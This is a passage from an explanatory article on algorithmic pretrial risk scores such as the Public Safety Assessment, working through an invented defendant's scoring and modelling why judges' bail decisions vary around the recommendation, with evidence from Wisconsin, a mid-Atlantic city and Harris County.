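# Algorithmic risk scores and judicial discretion: how a judge's freedom to depart from a score makes bail and detention outcomes uncertain

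## How a pretrial risk score is made and who decides after it

When the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to weigh the chance that the defendant will skip court or commit a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who is still legally innocent. Many American courts now give the judge a pretrial risk score, a number that ranks defendants by their chance of missing court or being arrested again. Court staff look up the defendant's record and age, a published formula turns those facts into the score, and often a table turns the score into a recommendation, such as release without payment. The formula always gives the same score for the same facts, but the law normally leaves the judge free to depart from the recommendation, so two defendants with the same score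 can receive different decisions in the same courtroom.

In *Best Practices in Pretrial*, Alsdorf and Ireland (2021) told officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, that people who spend even a few days in jail before trial may be more likely to plead guilty, receive harsher sentences, and lose their jobs or housing.

### Release, bail and detention

The mildest outcome is release on own recognizance, in which the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing. Wisconsin courts use a similar form of release, the signature bond. It names a sum that the defendant does not have to deposit and that the county can claim only if the defendant misses court or breaks another condition. Dane County rarely claimed the money in practice, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). With cash bail, the defendant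 stays in jail until someone deposits the full sum with the court. In many states a commercial bondsman will post it for a fee, but Wisconsin prohibits this. A judge can attach further conditions to release with or without cash bail, such as drug tests or an order to stay away from a victim.

Detention in the strict sense means that a judge orders a defendant held with no option to pay for release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a trial in Utah that judges there sometimes issue such an order, known as remand. Wisconsin law also has a procedure for detention, but it is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no case in which anyone had tried it. A Wisconsin court that wants to keep a defendant in jail sets a high cash bail instead. "Cash bail" can therefore mean a $200 formality or something close to a jail order, depending on the amount and who has to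 pay it.

The scores forecast two kinds of pretrial misconduct. A failure to appear is a missed court date; Greiner and colleagues count unexcused absences that led the court to issue a warrant. A new arrest, which researchers often label "new criminal activity", is an arrest or citation before the case ends, on at least one charge that could carry jail time. Both definitions depend on what courts and police did, which can differ from what the defendant did. The data omit a burglary that nobody solves but include an arrest that prosecutors later drop.

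### From booking to recommendation

Police in Madison, Wisconsin, arrest Cole, an invented 22-year-old defendant, for taking a car. Cole has a pending charge from an earlier arrest, one misdemeanour conviction that ended in a fine, and one missed court date from last year. Madison is in Dane County, where the Access to Justice Lab, a Harvard research group, ran a randomised trial of risk scores from 2017 to 2019 and recorded in unusual detail how the court worked.

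People arrested for a misdemeanour could pay a sum set by a statewide schedule and go home before any hearing. Cole is charged with a felony and has to wait in jail for a first appearance, which a local rule required within 48 hours of arrest. A court commissioner presides, doing the judge's job at this early stage. On the morning of the hearing, court employees called assessors receive a list of arrestees from the jail. They search Wisconsin's court records, the FBI's crime database and public databases from other places, then type what they find into a program. They completed 15 to 30 assessments on an average court day.

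The program computes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. Age is the only demographic factor among its nine inputs; the tool does not use race or gender. Each answer earns a whole number of points towards three separate totals. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. The row for a conviction "of either kind" reuses two of the nine inputs.

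| Factor | Answer that earns points | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 or younger | – | 2 | – | Yes |
| Current offence is violent | Yes | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) | No |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – | Yes |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – | No |
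| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 | Yes |
| Prior violent conviction | 1–2 / 3 or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | No |
| Missed court date, past two years | 1 / 2 or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – | One |
| Missed court date, older | Yes | 1 | – | – | No |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – | No |

On the failure-to-appear scale, Cole gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed court date, a total of 4 out of 7. On the new-arrest scale, Cole gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed court date, a total of 7 out of 13. The violence total is 2 out of 7.

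The program then squeezes the first two totals onto scales from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest):

| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Cole scores 4 for failure to appear and 5 for a new arrest. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, with 4 points or more counting as yes. Cole's total is below 4, so Cole has no flag.

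These numbers are ranks, and a rank of 5 out of 6 sounds worse than it is. Success rates differ from place to place, but in Montana, most defendants with Cole's new-arrest score of 5 are not arrested again before trial. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) puts their chance of staying free of arrest at 57%, and puts the chance of making court dates at 70% for defendants with Cole's failure-to-appear score.

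The PSA produces only the scores. The recommendation comes from a second, local table, the Decision-Making Framework (DMF). *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified form of the one Dane County used during the trial. It recommends a signature bond if both scaled scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise. It also recommends cash bail, whatever the two scores are, if there is a violence flag, a current charge for one of several serious violent offences, or extradition from elsewhere. None of these three conditions applies to Cole, but the new-arrest score is 5, so the printout for the hearing will recommend cash bail. The full table also recommended an amount of up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500.

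### Same inputs, same recommendation

Once the staff have recorded the facts, fixed rules determine the recommendation, without chance or judgement. If *x* is the nine recorded answers and *c* is the details of the charge and any extradition, the points table is a function *f* that gives the scores, *s* = *f*(*x*), and the local table is a function *g* that gives the recommendation, *r* = *g*(*s*, *c*). Two defendants with the same *x* and *c* get the same *r*, whoever runs the program and whichever commissioner is on duty. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the probability of any defendant in their data receiving a different recommendation was zero. This made their work harder, because the standard statistical methods for improving a rule need cases in which similar people got different recommendations.

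Even under a deterministic rule, a small difference in age can change the recommendation. If Cole were 23 and everything else were the same, the two points for youth would disappear. The new-arrest total would fall from 7 to 5, the scaled score would drop from 5 to 4, and the recommendation would change to a signature bond.

The PSA's points are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own second table. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places Cole's pair of scores in Risk Level 4 on a grid that runs to 5, and a violence flag raises a defendant by one level. In Dane County the same flag led straight to a cash bail recommendation. Official advice on these tables has also changed. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the DMF's successor, a grid that matches scores to levels of supervision, the lowest being own recognizance.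 The guide omits detention, which state and federal law govern, and its model tables contain no cash bail. In June 2021, Alsdorf and Ireland urged Dane County to switch to such a grid. Cole's cash bail recommendation therefore reflects the table used in the trial years, which matters here because the best evidence on how judges respond to scores comes from that period. Dane County (2026) has since joined a twelve-month review of its whole pretrial system with APPR's help.

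### A point system, widely used

The PSA is a table that a clerk could work through by hand, and it is typical in this respect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and concluded that most of those in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could find in this field was a decision aid for Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff could add them up easily.

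Simple tools of this sort predict moderately well. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to commit misconduct has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Scores from these tools are informative about risk, but they miss enough that a judge may know, or believe they know, something useful that the score leaves out.

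Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists another 148 counties and cities in 24 other states that use it, from Los Angeles County, with ten million people, to Harding County, New Mexico, with 657. Three of the counties joined in 2026. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

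### Where people enter

The formula is exact, but people enter the data it uses. Suppose the assessor overlooks Cole's missed court date because it is in another state's records. Cole's failure-to-appear score falls to 3 and the new-arrest score to 4, and the recommendation becomes a signature bond. Assessors have rules to reduce such errors. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) restricts the count to adult criminal history. In Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters, opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020), a Dane County assessor said the office would not hold against defendants anything it could not verify. Mistakes still happen, and *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) mentions a prominent San Francisco case in which bad data entry led to an inaccurate score for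 a man who was released and then committed a murder.

Some Dane County hearings took place before the prosecutor had settled on charges, so the assessors used the charges that the police proposed. The violence flag depends partly on whether the current offence counts as violent, so a police officer's choice of words on a form could in principle determine the flag. In some courts, staff can also alter or override a score before the judge sees it.

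Cole would next have a hearing in a courtroom attached to the jail, on an afternoon with 20 to 40 other defendants. It would typically last three to seven minutes. The commissioner has the PSA printout and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which the formula does not use. The prosecutor talks about the charges and Cole's record. The public defender may bring up a job, family nearby or years of living in the county, usually learned from an interview at the jail that morning. In Utah, by contrast, a judge makes the first decision from files on a screen, without a hearing or argument from either side.

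The commissioner has very little legal obligation to follow the recommendation. A judge may accept, modify or ignore it, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). This is the normal arrangement, although some jurisdictions have rules that give the recommendation more force. Cole's case shows why a conscientious commissioner might depart from it. Wisconsin law limits the amount of bail to what is necessary to make the defendant come back to court. Cole's new-arrest score led to the cash bail recommendation, but the failure-to-appear score of 4 was within the limit for a signature bond. Greiner and colleagues found that commissioners choosing between the two kinds of bond thought mainly about the next court date.

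Overall, bail decisions in Dane County were more lenient than the table recommended. Across roughly 8,000 assessments in the county's *PSA Visualizations* (2021), signature bonds made up 57% of recommendations and 71% of decisions. The table recommended cash bail above $2,500 in 29% of cases, and commissioners set a sum that high in 6%. Because these are totals rather than case-by-case comparisons, harsh and lenient departures can cancel out, so the number of disagreements is at least as large as the gap and probably larger.

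Cole may spend the night in jail whether the commissioner orders cash bail or a signature bond. With cash bail, Cole stays in jail until somebody pays, so a $500 bail can mean release for one defendant and weeks in jail for another with an identical file. With a signature bond, Cole may still be kept in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold Cole. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes such "holds" from immigration and other criminal justice agencies. In one set of 601 Dane County assessments, 21% of the defendants had a hold at the time of arrest. Cole's pending case could lead to one, because a new arrest can breach the terms of an earlier release. Imai and colleagues add that in Utah, a defendant whom the judge has cleared for release may also stay in jail to detox or undergo a psychiatric evaluation.

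The order can also change later. A defendant in Dane County could ask a circuit judge to review the bail as often as every 72 hours, but in practice this happened once in a case, or two or three times at most, and few of the reviewing judges looked at the PSA printout. A felony defendant who stays in jail for 90 days after asking for a speedy trial can have the cash bond changed to a signature bond. For these reasons, researchers generally say a judge "released" someone when the judge asked for no cash, and most of the data on judges and risk scores record that decision rather than when the defendant left jail.

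## Why the outcome is modelled as random when a judge decides

Anyone with Cole's arrest record and the two tables could have worked out before the hearing that the printout would recommend cash bail. They could not have worked out the commissioner's order in the same way. Some fraction of defendants with Cole's scores will get a signature bond and the rest will get cash bail, so the scores give only a probability for each order. An outcome is deterministic if the stated inputs fix it completely, and random if they fix only its probability. Outcomes can therefore be random for someone who has only the scores, even when the commissioner has a sound reason for every order.

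### The judge's own forecast

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, set out a simple model of a bail judge who has a risk score. The judge sees the recorded facts, *X*, the score that the algorithm computes from them, *a*(*X*), and the recommendation printed with it. The judge also has private information, *V*, which means facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the alleged offence. From all of this, judge *j* forms a personal forecast of the chance of misconduct, *h*ⱼ(*a*, *X*, *V*). Each judge also has a release threshold, *τ*ⱼ, the highest forecast at which that judge still releases a defendant. The decision rule is then:

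release if *h*ⱼ(*a*, *X*, *V*) ≤ *τ*ⱼ, and otherwise detain.

Two judges can read the same file and make different orders for two reasons. Their forecasts may differ because one gives more weight to a missed court date and the other to a pending charge. They may also agree on the forecast but differ in how much risk they tolerate. The score is one of several factors in the forecast, and a judge is free to give it little weight.

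The model assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law requires in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. A judge who also wants to spare people with jobs or children in effect applies different thresholds to different defendants, which makes the order even harder to predict from the score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a similar model and add noise, *ε*, to the human forecast. Noise covers influences on the judge that reveal little or nothing about risk, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Their examples of unrecorded facts that a judge may properly consider, *V*, are a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse. Remorse and demeanour can look much the same to a judge, so *V* and *ε* are harder to separate in a courtroom than in the model. With noise included, the judge releases if *h*ⱼ(*a*, *X*, *V*, *ε*) ≤ *τ*ⱼ.

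### What the score leaves open

Two defendants can have the same scores but different recorded facts. Take Dana, an invented 40-year-old with a pending charge, a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction, a past jail sentence and one missed court date from five years ago. Under the PSA's points table, Dana gets 3 points for failure to appear and 7 for a new arrest. These convert to scaled scores of 4 and 5, the same as Cole's, and neither defendant has a violence flag. Yet Cole is 22 and has never served a sentence, while Dana has a long record. A judge who thinks the points give too little weight to age or record has grounds to treat them differently.

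The private information, the judge and the noise are free to vary as well. A small invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that two commissioners share the work equally and think only about whether a defendant will come back to court. Both start from a forecast of 30%, roughly the rate at which Montana defendants with Cole's failure-to-appear score miss court. The strict commissioner gives a signature bond if the forecast is 25% or lower, and the lenient one if it is 35% or lower. The hearing then sometimes changes the forecast:

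| What the hearing brings out | Share of defendants | Forecast of a missed date | Strict commissioner | Lenient commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents are in court and promise to drive the defendant to hearings | 30% | 20% | Signature bond | Signature bond |
| Nothing new | 40% | 30% | Cash bail | Signature bond |
| The defendant gave the police a false name | 30% | 45% | Cash bail | Cash bail |

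The strict commissioner gives signature bonds to 30% of the defendants with these scores, and the lenient one gives them to 70%. Across the court, the probability of a signature bond is 50%, even though each commissioner always follows a fixed rule.

Noise makes the outcome even less predictable. Suppose the lenient commissioner's forecasts rise by ten points over a long afternoon. A defendant whose hearing reveals nothing new now has a forecast of 40%, which is over the threshold, and gets cash bail. A defendant with the same file would have received a signature bond two hours earlier.

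### A binding rule as the limiting case

If the law required the commissioners to follow the table, everyone with Cole's scores would get cash bail, so their probability of a signature bond would be 0. For defendants with low enough scores, it would be 1. A deterministic rule is therefore a special case of the probability model in which every probability is either 0 or 1.

A court can get close to that limit without a formal obligation to follow the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it, such as a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. In the invented court, this reluctance would work like a change of threshold. If reluctance to depart from a cash bail recommendation lowers each commissioner's threshold by six points, the strict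 commissioner's falls from 25% to 19% and the lenient one's from 35% to 29%. The strict commissioner then gives no signature bonds, the lenient one gives them only when the parents are in court, and the overall probability of a signature bond drops from 50% to 15%. With a reduction of sixteen points, the probability reaches zero, and the table determines every order even though the commissioners still sign them.

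There is evidence that recommendations influence judges in this way. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, separately from any effect of the risk prediction. Albright reads the results as consistent with recommendations changing the downside of certain decisions.

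In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a judge's response to a conflicting recommendation as random. Each judge has a default decision, the one they would make without the algorithm. If the recommendation agrees with the default, the judge makes that decision. If the two conflict, the judge follows the recommendation with probability *J* and keeps to the default with probability 1 − *J*. A judge with *J* = 0 ignores the recommendation, while one with *J* = 1 always follows it, as if it were binding.

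*J* may change from case to case. Drawing on psychology and economics, Raji and Liu suggest that judges may follow recommendations more when they see them often, and less after a run of high-risk predictions strains their capacity to respond or after they have seen predictions fail. If so, Cole's chance of a signature bond depends partly on the cases the same commissioner heard last month.

### Splitting the variance

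Variance measures how much outcomes differ from one another. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when the outcome is certain either way and highest, at 0.25, when both outcomes are equally likely.

Let *D* be 1 for release and 0 for detention. Write *p*(*a*) for the release rate among all defendants with score *a*, and *p*(*a*, *j*) for judge *j*'s release rate among those defendants. If each judge gets a similar mix of cases, the variance of *D* is the sum of three parts:

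- **Explained by the score:** the variance of *p*(*a*) across scores.
- **Between judges at the same score:** the variance of *p*(*a*, *j*) across judges, averaged over scores.
- **Within one judge at the same score:** the average of *p*(*a*, *j*) × (1 − *p*(*a*, *j*)).

The score accounts for all of the variance in outcomes under a binding rule, but for none of it in the invented court, where everyone has the same scores. The total variance there is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The commissioners' rates of 30% and 70% are each 20 points from the average, so the between-judge variance is 0.04, or 16% of the total. The other 84% arises within each commissioner's caseload. Because the table contains no noise, this 84% comes entirely from facts that came out at the hearing. A large within-judge share therefore does not prove that judges are inconsistent.

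The split can also hide differences between judges. Suppose two judges each release half of the defendants with a given score, but one releases the younger half and the other releases the older half. Their release rates are equal, so the between-judge part is zero, even though every defendant's outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

### A worked example from a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues provide the counts needed to try this on real bail decisions. Their data cover 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used its own tool instead of the PSA, but like the PSA, it produced two scores from 1 to 6. The recommendation was detention if the new-arrest score was 6, whatever the other score was. Otherwise it was release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

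| Recommendation | Cases | Share of cases | Left jail before trial | Release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 84.5% | 28,208 | 88.2% |
| Detention | 5,863 | 15.5% | 3,142 | 53.6% |
| All | 37,855 | 100% | 31,350 | 82.8% |

The total variance is 0.828 × 0.172, or 0.1423. The variance is 0.882 × 0.118 among defendants recommended for release and 0.536 × 0.464 among those recommended for detention. The average of these two, weighted by group size, is 0.1267. The recommendation accounts for the difference, 0.0156, which is 11% of the total. The other 89% is variation among defendants with the same recommendation.

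The recommendation can matter a good deal even though it accounts for only 11% of the variance in outcomes. Release rates in the two groups differ by 35 percentage points, which is a large gap for a defendant. The share is small because few defendants got a detention recommendation and because neither group's release rate is close to 0% or 100%. Outcomes in the group recommended for detention are almost as uncertain as they can be, so that group contributes 30% of the remaining variance with only 15.5% of the cases.

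The recommendation is of little help in predicting individual outcomes. Guessing that the judge's order will match the recommendation is right 81.7% of the time, while guessing release for every defendant is right 82.8% of the time. Release is the better guess even for defendants with a detention recommendation, because more than half of them were released.

"Released" in these figures means everyone who left jail before the case ended, including those who paid bail. Of the defendants who got out despite a detention recommendation, 82% had monetary bail, compared with 32% of those who got out in line with a release recommendation. Many apparent overrides were thus cases in which the judge set bail and the defendant paid it, usually through a deposit of 10%. Angelova and colleagues treat a low bail as a decision to release and a high one as a decision to detain, but the printed report gave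 judges no information about what a defendant could afford. Release therefore also depends on the defendant's money, which the score does not determine.

Counting only people released without monetary bail changes the release rates sharply, to about 59% for defendants with a release recommendation and 9% for those with a detention recommendation. But the share of variance that the recommendation explains rises only from 11% to about 13%. Under either measure, most of the variation is still among defendants with the same recommendation.

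Published figures allow only a rough estimate of how much of the variance in release comes from differences between judges. Judges' overall release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. If judges were spread evenly between 70% and 95%, differences in severity would account for about 4% of the variance. Even in the extreme case, with every judge at either 70% or 100%, the figure would be about 15%. The true spread is probably narrower than the observed one, because some judges handled few cases and their rates are partly luck. When a judge's overall release rate was 10 percentage points higher, release was about 9 points higher among defendants recommended for release and 12 points higher among those recommended for detention.

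That leaves about 85% of the variance within a single judge's cases at the same recommendation. Some of it comes from recorded facts that a two-way recommendation leaves out. When Angelova and colleagues predicted release from the detailed score and all of the algorithm's inputs, they explained 20–21% of the variance, nearly double the 11%. About four-fifths was still unexplained, though a more flexible method than their linear regression might explain somewhat more.

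Private information accounts for part of the remainder. Among defendants with the same score and similar recorded facts, the release rate was 12–14 percentage points lower for homeless people and 6–10 points lower for people with no telephone number. It was 21–24 points lower when a pretrial services officer had advised the judge to override the algorithm, nearly always in favour of detention. These are correlations, and the homelessness figure may partly reflect differences in ability to pay bail.

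### Sharp and blurred cutoffs

Under a binding rule, a graph of release rates against scores would be a step, with 100% of defendants released up to the cutoff and none beyond it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the detailed new-arrest score ran from 0 to 30, and the recommendation changed from release to detention between 18 and 19 points. The release rate fell by only about 14 percentage points at that cutoff, and it declined gradually on either side as the score rose.

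In the model, each judge applies a sharp cutoff to their own forecast, which the printed score only partly determines. Forecasts vary among defendants with 18 points, and cutoffs vary among judges, so averaging over both blurs many sharp steps into a slope. The small step that remains shows the effect of the printout itself.

Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives a formula for such a slope. If the unobserved influences follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability of a choice is *e*ᶻ/(1 + *e*ᶻ), where *z* is the net weight of the observed influences in its favour. The mid-Atlantic release rates correspond to a *z* of 2.0 after a release recommendation and 0.14 after a detention recommendation. Values of 5 and −5 would give release rates of 99.3% and 0.7%, which would look like a binding rule to most observers.

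The 14-point step also gives an estimate of how often the recommendation changes the outcome. In Raji and Liu's model, a judge without the algorithm would release a borderline defendant with probability *q*. A release recommendation raises this to *q* + *J*(1 − *q*), because the judge gives up a default of detention with probability *J*. A detention recommendation lowers it to *q* − *Jq*. The difference is *J* for any value of *q*, so a drop of 14 points implies a *J* of about 0.14.

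On this reading, judges in the city agreed with the recommendation 82% of the time, but when it conflicted with their own view of a borderline case, they followed it only about one time in seven. Most of the agreement came from judges who would have made the same decision anyway.

The estimate of 0.14 assumes that judges are as ready to follow a harsh recommendation as a lenient one. The printed score also changed from 5 to 6 at the same point as the recommendation, so the step combines the effects of both. And if a judge responded to a detention recommendation by setting bail that the defendant then paid, the figures record no change, so judges' response may well have been larger than 0.14.

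### Is the judge really unpredictable?

A judge could fairly object to having decisions modelled as random. In the invented court, anyone who knows the strict commissioner's threshold and what happened at the hearing can predict the decision with certainty. If real judges are like this, their decisions look random only because researchers have incomplete data, and it seems unfair to attribute that randomness to the judge.

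Some evidence supports the judge's side. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found that small decision trees could reproduce most of the bail decisions of most magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When they checked 100 of the decisions that no good tree could reproduce, they traced every one to an error on a form or to information missing from their data. But a written reason can nearly always be found afterwards, and finding one does not establish that the magistrate would have made the same order if the case had come up on another day.

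Train's textbook accepts the objection's premise and shows why a probability model is still appropriate. Observed factors *x* and unobserved factors *ε* together fully determine a choice. Someone who sees only *x* cannot predict the choice exactly, so its probability is the probability that the unobserved factors lead to it. Train's *ε* is broader than the noise in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model because it includes everything the researcher does not see, good reasons as well as bad.

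Whether an outcome is random therefore depends on what one holds fixed. In the invented court, suppose a defendant's case will go to the lenient commissioner and the hearing will bring out nothing new. Someone who knows only the scores would put the probability of a signature bond at 50%. The public defender, who has seen the rota, would put it at 70%, and someone who also knows what will come out at the hearing would put it at 100%. All three are correct given what each person knows. When we ask whether the same score leads to the same outcome, we hold only the score fixed, so 50% is the relevant answer, even if the commissioners reason in an orderly way.

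The objection does identify a real gap in the statistics, though, because the leftover variance has two different sources. The first is missing information, where two defendants with the same score differ in some way that the judge saw but the data omit. The second is true inconsistency, where one judge makes different orders even though the recorded facts and the private information are the same. Recording more facts about defendants could reduce the first kind of variance but not the second. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from most court records, because in both cases they see only equal scores and unequal outcomes.

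One way to separate the effect of private information from other causes of differing decisions is to record everything the judge sees. This is nearly impossible where lawyers argue in person, but the Utah judges in the trial by Imai and colleagues made their first decisions from electronic files. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officers' sworn accounts, and used a language model to turn the text into variables. Their data therefore include the information that would otherwise have been private to the judge. If one judge treats two equivalent files differently, something other than the files must explain the difference.

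The statistical method relies on judges giving different orders to defendants with similar files. It compares these defendants to estimate what would have happened under a different order, which would be impossible if every judge applied one fixed rule to the files. It also assumes that the reason for the different orders was unrelated to how the defendants would later behave.

Another approach is to look for influences that plainly should not matter. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points (standard error 1.7), then returned to normal. The drop looks like noise in the strict sense, because the mix of defendants had hardly changed and the judge was usually not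 the one who had released the person in the violent case.

Even if half of all cases had followed such an event, a swing of 5.4 points would account for only about 0.5% of the variance in release. Many other small influences could add up to much more, and nobody has measured them all in this city. On this evidence, the large unexplained share is some unknown mixture of relevant facts, irrelevant facts, ability to pay and inconsistency, so it should not be read as a measure of judicial caprice.

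The identity of the judge is a separate source of uncertainty, because a strict judge and a lenient judge may decide the same case differently even if both are perfectly consistent and have complete information. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 60 judges rotated through a court that ran day and night, and among defendants arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge was close to random. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. For the defendant, it is closer to true chance than anything in the judge's reasoning.

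### When a deterministic model is better

For some purposes, treating the outcome as random would be a mistake. An official who wants to know how many more cash bail recommendations a new table would produce should run old cases through it. The same method works for actual outcomes wherever the law makes the recommendation binding or a computer carries it out without a judge.

A deterministic model can also be a good approximation where judges have discretion but hardly use it. At the lower risk scores in the mid-Atlantic city, there was generally at least one judge who released every defendant. For those judges and scores, "released" is more useful than a probability above 99 percent. The approximation is poor for defendants with a detention recommendation, whose chances of release were close to even.

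Finally, a probability doesn't help much in reviewing a single order. If Cole gets cash bail and asks a circuit judge to reconsider, the circuit judge can read the officer's account, hear both lawyers and ask what the commissioner relied on. The private information is then no longer hidden, so the useful model is the commissioner's actual rule applied to Cole's facts, and the circuit judge has to decide whether Wisconsin law permits it.

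## How consistent judges are with themselves and with each other

One way to test judges' consistency is to find pairs of defendants with similar records and check whether they got the same order. Comparing cases decided by the same judge tests whether that judge is consistent, while comparing cases decided by different judges tests whether the choice of judge matters. Manchanda and colleagues made both comparisons using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They also tried to work out the rule each magistrate followed.

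### Who gets a hearing in Houston

Most people arrested for a misdemeanour in Harris County never have a bail hearing. In 2019 the county settled a lawsuit over jailing people who could not afford bail. The resulting consent decree, which a federal court enforces, requires prompt release without payment in most misdemeanour cases. Six categories of defendant see a magistrate instead, including people accused of domestic violence or repeat drunk driving and people arrested while on pretrial release. These categories made up 23% of the county's misdemeanour cases in 2025, according to *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County* (Garrett, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Brandon Garrett and Songman Kang, who co-wrote the consistency study, are on the team that monitors the decree for the court.

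At the hearing, the magistrate listens to a prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond and a secured bond. A personal bond, like Wisconsin's signature bond, requires no money up front. To impose a secured bond, which requires money up front, the magistrate must find "clear and convincing" evidence of danger or flight risk and give reasons.

Manchanda and colleagues started with 531,921 cases from 2020 to early 2025. They left out automatic releases, personal bonds that a magistrate approved without a hearing, defendants with holds, and incomplete records. These exclusions removed many of the easy releases, and magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the remaining decisions.

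It is unclear whether these magistrates saw a risk score. The county's courts had adopted the PSA in 2017, as Arnold Ventures announced at the time. An undated presentation from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, says Harris County judges had the PSA at the bail hearing, along with the defendant's full criminal history, which often led them to look past the score.

For 2020 to 2025, the study mentions only a Pretrial Services report, which recommends for or against a personal bond, and a state "public safety report". Texas law bars the state report from including a risk score or a bail recommendation, according to The Recorder (2022), a Texas court-training publication. The Harris County Criminal Courts at Law's *Rules of Court* (2022) do not include a risk score among the factors a hearing officer should weigh when changing bail, and Harris County Pretrial Services' *Frequently Asked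 Questions* do not mention one. The PSA may still have been in the file, but the study lists no score among its variables, so its results can show how magistrates treat similar records but not how anyone responds to a score.

### A flowchart for each magistrate

The researchers described each magistrate's decisions with decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has more than one earlier warrant, and each path through it ends in a prediction. The researchers allowed at most five questions on any path.

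Several different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well. For the magistrate called Judge 17 in the study, one good tree uses age, while another uses a medical condition instead. Choosing only one would give a false impression of what Judge 17 cares about, so the researchers collected every tree that scored within 1% of the best on a measure that penalises both errors and complexity. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The smallest set had 7 trees and the largest 1,188.

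A decision counts as unexplainable if every tree in that magistrate's set predicts it incorrectly. About 18% of all decisions were unexplainable, and the share ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. Some of that range may come from the method, because 7 trees are more likely to all be wrong about a decision than 1,188 trees are.

Manchanda and colleagues then read the hearing records for a sample of 100 unexplainable decisions. Some were clerical errors. In one, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond, and the database recorded a personal bond although the magistrate's notes argued against it. Others depended on events outside Harris County, such as custody elsewhere that had caused a defendant to miss court. In the rest, the magistrate had used details of the offence, for which the database records only the charge. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault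 charge. One had made threats and slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and got a personal bond. The other, who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, did not get one.

All 100 decisions fell into one of these groups, which is good evidence that the data often have gaps. It is weaker evidence that the gaps caused the mismatches, because the researchers did not report a similar check of decisions that the trees predicted correctly. The files for many of those decisions presumably also contain vivid details that the database lacks.

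### How good is the fit?

The researchers removed the unexplainable decisions and fitted a new tree to the rest for each magistrate. Each new tree matched between 75% and 100% of that magistrate's remaining decisions, and 17 of the 21 trees matched at least 85%. The paper's claim that most of these magistrates "behave algorithmically" rests mainly on this result.

The trouble is that the researchers had just discarded the decisions that simple trees could not predict. Four magistrates for whom the paper gives both figures show how much difference this may have made:

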